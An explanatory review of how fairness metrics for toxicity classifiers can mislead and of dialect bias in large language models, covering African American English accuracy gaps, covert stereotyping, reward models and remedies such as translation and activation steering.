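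For example, suppose 100 harmless posts are labeled "Black author" and the classifier flags ten of them. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 are by other people, and that 20 harmless posts by Black authors are missing from the group. In the worst case, the classifier flags all the missing posts and none of the wrongly included ones, so it flags 30 of the 100 posts that Black authors really wrote. The measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 30%. If the labels misplaced half the group, the true rate could be as high as 60%, and the guarantee would be of little use.

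The researchers also developed two training methods that protect the true groups. One applies DRO, requiring the classifier to meet the limit for every possible group within distance $\gamma_g$ of the labelled one. The other uses a small sample with both noisy and true labels to estimate how likely each example is to belong to each group. They tested both on predicting income from census records and default from credit records, after randomly changing 10% to 50% of the group labels. Ordinary fairness training met the limits on the noisy groups but broke them on the true groups by more as the noise increased. At every noise level, both new methods met the limits on the true groups on average, but they made more errors overall. The method that used the small sample made fewer errors than DRO.

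None of the data was text, and the researchers' charts show that a classifier that answers "no" for everyone would also have met the limits. The guarantee covers only the groups that someone has named, and Wang and colleagues warn that people who belong to two groups at once may still be badly served.

Broad categories such as "LGBTQ" can hide a gap between the groups they combine, even if every label is correct. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of 900 harmless comments about gay people and 40% of 100 about transgender people. The combined rate is 13%. Pooling the three reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang studied would also hide how much less the systems agreed with the community on the n-word than on the other two.

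Measuring error rates separately by race and by gender can completely hide a gap between groups defined by both. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% for comments about Black women and white men, and 10% for comments about Black men and white women, with equally many comments about each of the four groups. The rate is then 20% for comments about Black people, white people, women and men.

Repairs may also work less well on narrower groups. In the CelebA experiment, Maheshwari and colleagues found that when groups were defined by one attribute, the best method lowered the worst group's false positive rate by 26 points compared with ordinary training. With four attributes, the improvement was only three points. They attribute the worse results to narrower groups having fewer training examples.

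An alternative is to search for badly served groups that nobody has named. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for models that move to a new setting, such as another hospital. The user chooses a minimum group size and a minimum drop in performance, and the test checks whether any group definable from the recorded variables exceeds both. A drop in overall accuracy from 85% to 83% could mean a loss of two points for everyone, or of 20 points for a tenth of the patients and none for the rest. A platform could use the same idea to check a new version of its classifier, but it would need variables that capture differences such as dialect.

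Finally, a group's score can be high because a shortcut gives the right answer for that group. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, a network correctly classified 92.0% of the Waterbirds images that show waterbirds on water. When the researcher pasted the same birds onto other water backgrounds, accuracy was 93.2%, but on land backgrounds it fell to 40.6%. Similarly, a toxicity classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity could do well on toxic comments containing it. Testing the classifier on harmless comments with the same word, or swapping the word for another identity term, would reveal the problem.

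### Reporting one kind of error

A classifier can appear to treat a language fairly because it can barely process it. Suppose it gives unfamiliar text a low toxicity score by default. It might flag 10% of harmless English messages and miss 20% of abusive ones, but flag only 1% of harmless messages in Hindi written in Latin script and miss 95% of abusive ones. Hindi speakers would seem better treated if we compared only false positive rates, although they would have almost no protection from abuse. In their study of eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system processes worst can look the most fairly treated by this measure.

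Reporting only precision has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), 94% of the comments that GPT-4.1 flagged were toxic, but it missed 42% of the toxic comments. With extra context, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed only 21% of the toxic comments but flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

A repair can look successful if a paper reports only false positives. Maheshwari and colleagues tested a method that removes information about age, race, gender and country from a hate speech classifier's input representation. The worst group's false positive rate fell from 47% to 38%, and differential fairness on false positives improved from 0.44 to 0.28. But the share of hate speech that the classifier caught fell from 77% to 38% in the worst-served group and from 96% to 73% in the best-served. The false positive and detection figures may come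 from differently tuned models, and the lower false positive rate varied greatly between runs. The loss of detection was much larger than its variation.

### In defence of worst-group scores

Averages hide far more than worst-group scores do, as ordinary training on CivilComments shows. The choice of score also affects which model developers keep. Yang and colleagues compared ways to decide, without group labels, when to stop training. On CivilComments, stopping when average accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below what the best possible stopping point would have given. The gap was only 3.2 points when training stopped at the highest accuracy on the worse of the two classes, toxic or harmless.

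Defenders of robustness methods can also argue that these are faults of reporting, not of training. This argument works well for GroupDRO against the charge of levelling down, because making results worse for a better-served group does not improve GroupDRO's objective. It is weaker for methods that penalise gaps between groups, since levelling down is one way to reduce the penalty. Reporting is also never entirely separate from training, because researchers use the score they plan to report to choose a model's settings.

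### Figures that would reveal the problem

*SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, comes close to a good reporting format. For each group, it gives the number of cases, the share of harmful texts caught, the false positive rate and AUC, with 95% confidence intervals for both rates and AUC. The service caught at least as large a share of harmful texts in Ukrainian and mixed-language text as in English (88.6%). But it flagged 4.3% of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English. That difference may be chance, since the intervals overlap, but reporting only the share of harmful texts caught would have hidden it.

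Confidence intervals matter most for small groups and for rates of zero. In a test of sentence pairs by Ravuru and Srivastava, the worst group had only 87 examples, and three methods each got 67 of them right (77.01%). The 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 67% to 85%. If a classifier flags none of 100 harmless texts, its actual false positive rate could still be 3.7%. At that rate, on a platform where 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, about 80% of its flags would be wrong.

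Sabadin and colleagues show that the measured gap between the best- and worst-served groups also depends on the size of the test, because chance inflates the gap more in smaller tests. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless text in each of eleven languages, the gap will average about seven points in a test with 200 texts per language and about two points in a test with 2,000. A developer could therefore report a smaller gap just by using a larger test.

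Even complete error rates can mislead when the test labels are wrong. A classifier that repeats the annotators' mistakes will score perfectly in every cell, as in the earlier example of 180 wrong labels among 900 harmless posts. The table lists the figures that would reveal each problem.

| Problem | What to report |
|---|---|
| Errors move between cells | Both error rates for every group, before and after the repair, with the number of texts |
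| Levelling down | Whether each group's own rates improved, and whether they meet a fixed limit |
| The classifier only became stricter or more lenient | The threshold, and BPSN and BNSP AUC for each group |
| Noisy group labels | The source of the labels, the estimated share that are wrong, and how far this could change each rate |
| Broad categories and intersections | Rates for the narrowest groups and combinations with enough texts to measure |
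| Reliance on a shortcut | How often the answer changes when only the identity or dialect does |
| Chance differences | Confidence intervals, results from several training runs, and the gap expected if all groups had equal rates |
| Biased test labels | Both error rates measured again with labels from people who know the dialect and the setting |

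## Have large language models closed the gap?

Dialect affects the accuracy of large language models less than it did two years ago, but a gap remains in the newest models that researchers have tested. It remains even though large language models learn from far more text than the classifiers in the earlier sections did and can handle almost any wording.

The answer also depends on which of three effects a researcher measures. A model may give more wrong answers when someone asks a question in AAE. It may describe the writer of an AAE text in harsher terms than the writer of the same text in SAE. Or it may reply or continue a text in SAE, whichever dialect the user writes in. A tutoring program could correctly solve every problem a student writes in AAE and still rate the student as less able.

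### Wrong answers

Lin and colleagues tested models available in late 2024 on their reasoning questions, each in SAE and in an AAE speaker's version. GPT-4o answered 83.2% of the SAE questions correctly and 71.6% of the AAE ones. About four-fifths of that drop came from the planning problems, in which the model works out how long a set of steps takes when some can run at the same time. GPT-4o's accuracy on these was 78.3% in SAE and 31.2% in AAE. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its accuracy on the AAE planning problems rose to 66.2%, and the overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. GPT-4o could evidently understand most of the AAE questions, but it needed to write out more of its reasoning to answer them correctly.

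In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test with newer models on a corrected version of the questions. The table combines results from both studies. The last column shows how many more errors each model made in AAE than in SAE.

| Model | Study | SAE | AAE | Drop in points | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lin and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lin and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 41% |
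| o1-preview | Lin and colleagues | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 Mini, step by step | Yang | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, step by step | Yang | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| Qwen3, larger version, step by step | Yang | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |

The drop was much smaller for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, than for GPT-4o. The drop does not seem to have shrunk since then. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Yang turned the questions into multiple choice, removed duplicates and made the planning problems harder. But all eight models Yang tested did worse in AAE, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

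Small flaws in a test matter more when a model gets nine questions in ten right. A drop of 3.1 points on 1,200 questions is about 37 questions. AAE speakers wrote the AAE versions, and other people checked them for missing information, but if three rewrites in a hundred were ambiguous or had lost a detail, they alone could produce the gap. Yang also had a language model correct the grammar of some SAE questions, which may have made those slightly easier. Asking AAE speakers to answer both versions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions.

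The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Those models may make so few mistakes on these questions that a gap between groups could hardly appear. A useful test would then need harder questions.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, created the dialect versions with software that applies grammatical rules at rates typical of each dialect. They used it on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects), leaving the answer options and reference passages in SAE. With AAE grammar, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 1.9 points lower on BoolQ, 0.7 on SciQ and 2.3 on MMLU. For two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, the change ranged from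 a drop of 3.6 points to a rise of 0.1.

The paper's abstract gives a far larger figure, a reduction in accuracy of up to 20%. That figure counts only questions a model had answered correctly in SAE, so accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. The largest such drop was 21.6 points, for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English. Over all the MMLU questions, however, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both varieties. This is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The new wording mostly changed which of the model's guesses were right, and a paraphrase in SAE might have done the same.

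Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time and found three that lowered accuracy a lot: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a shop on the corner"), a missing "is" before a noun, and "y'all" for "you". In the American dialects, each of these accounted for 64% to 85% of the accuracy lost on the questions it could apply to. Pan and colleagues suggest training models on questions with a few altered constructions. This would take little effort but would probably leave part of the gap, because in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, AAE speakers' own rewrites lowered accuracy more than rules did.

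### Looking for the cause inside the model

Yang also tested whether the gap comes from how language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin" takes two or more. On average, AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than the same tweets in SAE. If these extra splits caused the errors, feeding the models one character at a time should have closed the gap. Yang tried this on nine models, and the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

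Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. The models' next-token predictions were about as uncertain on AAE questions as on SAE questions with random character errors. But AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while none of the other alterations lowered it by more than 1.2. This agrees with the earlier comparisons between dialect and typos.

The same paper also compares gradients, the directions in which training on a text would change the model's weights. Two unrelated SAE questions had gradients with a similarity of 0.57, where 1 means identical, while an SAE question and its own AAE version had a similarity of only 0.35. Yang infers that AAE content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE content. But deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE question gave 0.36, and alternating capital and small letters gave 0.29, so the measure seems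 to respond mainly to the surface of the text. A different gradient is also not necessarily less useful, and Yang did not train any models to test this.

### Harsher descriptions of the speaker

In the 1960s, linguists began to study prejudice about speech with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear the same message in different accents or dialects and rate the speaker's character. Because the message does not change, a difference in ratings should come from the accent or dialect.

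Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique to language models in 2024 and called it matched-guise probing. They put an AAE or SAE text into a sentence such as "A person who says … is" and compared how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $w$, the association with AAE is

$$q(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{AAE text})}{P(w \mid \text{SAE text})}$$

averaged over many texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE text and 0.001 after the SAE text, $q$ is 0.69. A value of zero means that dialect makes no difference.

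The method's strength is that the prompt never mentions race. When the researchers asked models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. But they matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials the models more often convicted AAE speakers or sentenced them to death. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and polite, did not remove the hidden associations.

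Two recent articles describe the same newer experiment of this kind, so they should count as one piece of evidence. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who won a best paper award at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) covers the same paper and comes from the researchers' own university.

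Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They tested which adjectives ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) associated with the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The adjectives included "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". They found that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

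The Nigerian varieties address a weakness in earlier work. When a model rates AAE below SAE, the cause could be the race it associates with the dialect or the dialect's low prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin come from the same country but differ in prestige, so a gap between them would be hard to attribute to race.

Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference in the models' responses has to come from the dialect, because the four versions mean the same thing. This holds only if the versions also match in tone and formality, which is difficult to achieve with Pidgin. The experiment's more than half a million scores all depend on the same 260 groups of sentences, so a flaw in how the sentences were matched would affect every score. Abdullah told Smith that the bias lies in the probabilities of words, not in the text that a model finally produces. Ordinary tests will therefore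 miss it, and the scores do not measure how many applicants a screening tool would reject.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models for ratings, which is closer to a real decision. They used 2,019 AAE tweets, each with an SAE version written by a crowdworker. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. AAE tweets got worse scores than their SAE versions, and the difference grew when the model saw both versions together. It also grew when the prompt named the dialects, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show the side-by-side effect.

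The task may partly explain the larger difference. Two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect, so a model comparing them has little else to base its scores on. Real job applications differ in many other ways. But tools that rank applicants or posts do compare texts, so testing a model on one text at a time could underestimate the bias in these tools. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that in speech, models from Google and OpenAI also scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

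### Does the label change with the dialect?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests whether models treat the two versions of a text alike and which version they prefer to continue. Its dataset, REAL-AAE, contains the 17,479 pairs of tweets and SAE translations mentioned earlier, plus a translation of each SAE text back into AAE. The researchers asked six open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, to label each text positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of the AAE tweets got a different label from their SAE versions.

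Some of these differences could come from poor translation, such as a lost insult. The back-translation is there to catch such cases, because an insult that disappeared on the way into SAE is unlikely to return on the way back. The researchers therefore propose conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), which counts only tweets whose label survives the round trip:

$$\mathrm{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{SAE}} \mid y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}\right)$$

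Here each $y$ is the model's label for one version of the text. The measure also leaves out back-translations that native speakers of AAE had not judged natural. By this stricter measure, labels still differed in 13% to 48% of pairs, so the researchers conclude that translation explains little of the disagreement.

However, the measure does not distinguish dialect bias from erratic labelling. A model that chose between "positive" and "negative" by tossing a coin would have a cDGI of 0.5 and no dialect bias. The lowest score in the audit, 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B, is close to that. The published figures imply that this model gave the same label to the two AAE versions of a tweet only about 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the AAE and SAE versions. Most of its inconsistency was therefore unrelated to the change of dialect.

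Gemma 3 27B had the smallest gap, but its results are better evidence of a dialect effect. It gave the two AAE versions the same label about 97% of the time and the AAE and SAE versions the same label only 85% of the time. Comparing each SAE text with a paraphrase in SAE would show, for every model, whether the labels change because of the dialect or because of the rewording.

### Continuing in SAE

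The same researchers split each tweet into a beginning and an ending and measured how well each model predicted the ending. All six models predicted the SAE ending better than the AAE ending, even when the beginning was in AAE. In a multiple-choice version, Phi-4 picked the SAE ending for 59.9% of AAE beginnings.

The paper's conclusion that all six models systematically favour SAE is a little too strong. In the multiple-choice audit, Gemma 3 picked the matching AAE ending 63.4% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 picked AAE endings close to 50% of the time whatever the beginning. Gemma's result is also unstable, since the unmodified model picked the AAE ending only 42.9% of the time in the later test of remedies, which used 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference in samples this large.

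To find out which features of AAE trigger the preference, the researchers measured how much more probable each model made the SAE ending than the AAE ending after each kind of beginning, then added the two differences. In every model, the total was highest for sentences with distinctive AAE syntax, especially negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation ("ain't nobody"). Verb markers such as habitual "be" had smaller effects. The ranking of features is more informative than the size of the totals, because the total can be positive even for a model that always matches the user's dialect, if it prefers SAE after an SAE beginning more strongly than it prefers AAE after an AAE one.

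Part of this preference may come from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on AAE texts than on mainstream English ones. They also often gave AAE texts lower scores.

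Yang's results suggest that the preference is less uniform than that. Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer to a question written in SAE and in AAE. On average, they scored the answer slightly higher after the SAE version for programming questions, and slightly higher after the AAE version for logic and planning questions. But Yang changed only the dialect of the question, so the experiment does not test whether reward models penalise a reply in AAE.

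*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* tests model replies using 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Given five turns of a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini had to write the next one as the speaker would have said it. A classifier for five features of AAE grammar detected at least one in 14% of the real next turns, 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's, 7.1% of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0% of Gemini's with reasoning.

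Gemini with reasoning was also by far the best at recognising the same features when asked to find them, so a failure to notice the dialect cannot fully explain the shortfall. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because 14% of 100 turns could easily reflect a true rate of 9% or 20%. The prompts may also have made the models more likely to use SAE, since each included a one-line summary of what the next turn should convey, such as "the speaker mentions they don't know".

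Telling a model more about the speaker does not reliably help. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write interviews in the voice of African Americans from particular cities. Real interviewees used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences. Gemma 2 used it in 254, and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. The prompt gave the speaker's race but did not ask for AAE, so GPT-4o-mini's low figure is not necessarily a failure. The content was worse than the grammar, because many of the invented life stories involved absent fathers, gangs, or an escape through basketball or the army.

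### Translation, fine-tuning and steering

The simplest remedy is to translate the user's text into SAE before the model processes it. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each question in Standard English and then answer it. This generally improved accuracy on both the AAE and SAE versions, but the AAE scores with rephrasing were still below the SAE scores without it. The answers also became longer, so AAE speakers would pay more for less accurate answers if the company charges by the token.

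Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through extra training. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the trait scores it had given the SAE version. This is the same idea as counterfactual pairing of identity terms. The gaps shrank for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it was given both versions side by side.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes how this works. At each layer of the network, the researchers record the internal state $h$ (a long list of numbers) after an AAE text and after its SAE version. They average the differences over 7,000 pairs and rescale the result to length 1, which gives a "dialect direction" $\hat v$. They then find the four layers that most affect the preference for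 AAE or SAE endings, by damaging the AAE words in the input and checking which layers' original states bring the preference for AAE back. While the model runs, they add the direction at those layers:

$$h' = h + \beta\, w\, \hat v$$

Here $\beta$ sets the overall strength, and $w$ is larger for layers that matter more.

After an AAE beginning, steering made the six models choose the AAE ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on matching endings produced an increase of only 6 to 12 points. The choice of SAE endings after SAE beginnings changed by no more than 3 points, and scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5. Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73.0%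 of the time and the original 9.8%.

These are good results for continuing a text, but the effect of steering on classification is less clear. Sentiment labels for the AAE and SAE versions agreed more often, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Steering adds the same numbers to the internal states of both versions, so the difference between them stays the same at that layer. The extra agreement must arise later in the network, and it could come from the model choosing one label more often. These tests also do not show whether steering would help a model solve a problem written in AAE.

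### Removing the bias or removing the dialect

The steering-method paper objects to translation on principle, arguing that it "erases the dialect rather than mitigating bias against it". The model remains as biased as before but never sees the text that would trigger the bias.

Whether translating a prompt into SAE matters depends on what the user wants back. Someone who asks how long a set of tasks will take wants the right number, and would lose nothing of value if a background translation made the answer more reliable. The practical objection in that case would be that translation has not yet closed the gap. But when a user asks a model to finish a message to a friend, the ending should sound like the rest of the message, and translating it into SAE would prevent that.

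Moderation falls between these cases. The classifier can judge a translation that nobody else sees, and any post it allows would still appear in the author's own words. But the translator has to recognise friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs, which classifiers already misjudge. When it softens such language, the classifier may stop over-flagging harmless posts but start missing abuse.

Steering has the opposite problem, because some AAE speakers do not want a machine to imitate them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites a study in which AAE-speaking evaluators rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features their replies contained. The steering paper cites research in which Black users found it hurtful to be corrected to SAE but wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses AAE. Letting people choose the variety of the reply would fit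 both findings better than steering every conversation. It would not make the answers more accurate or change how the model rates the person who wrote the question.
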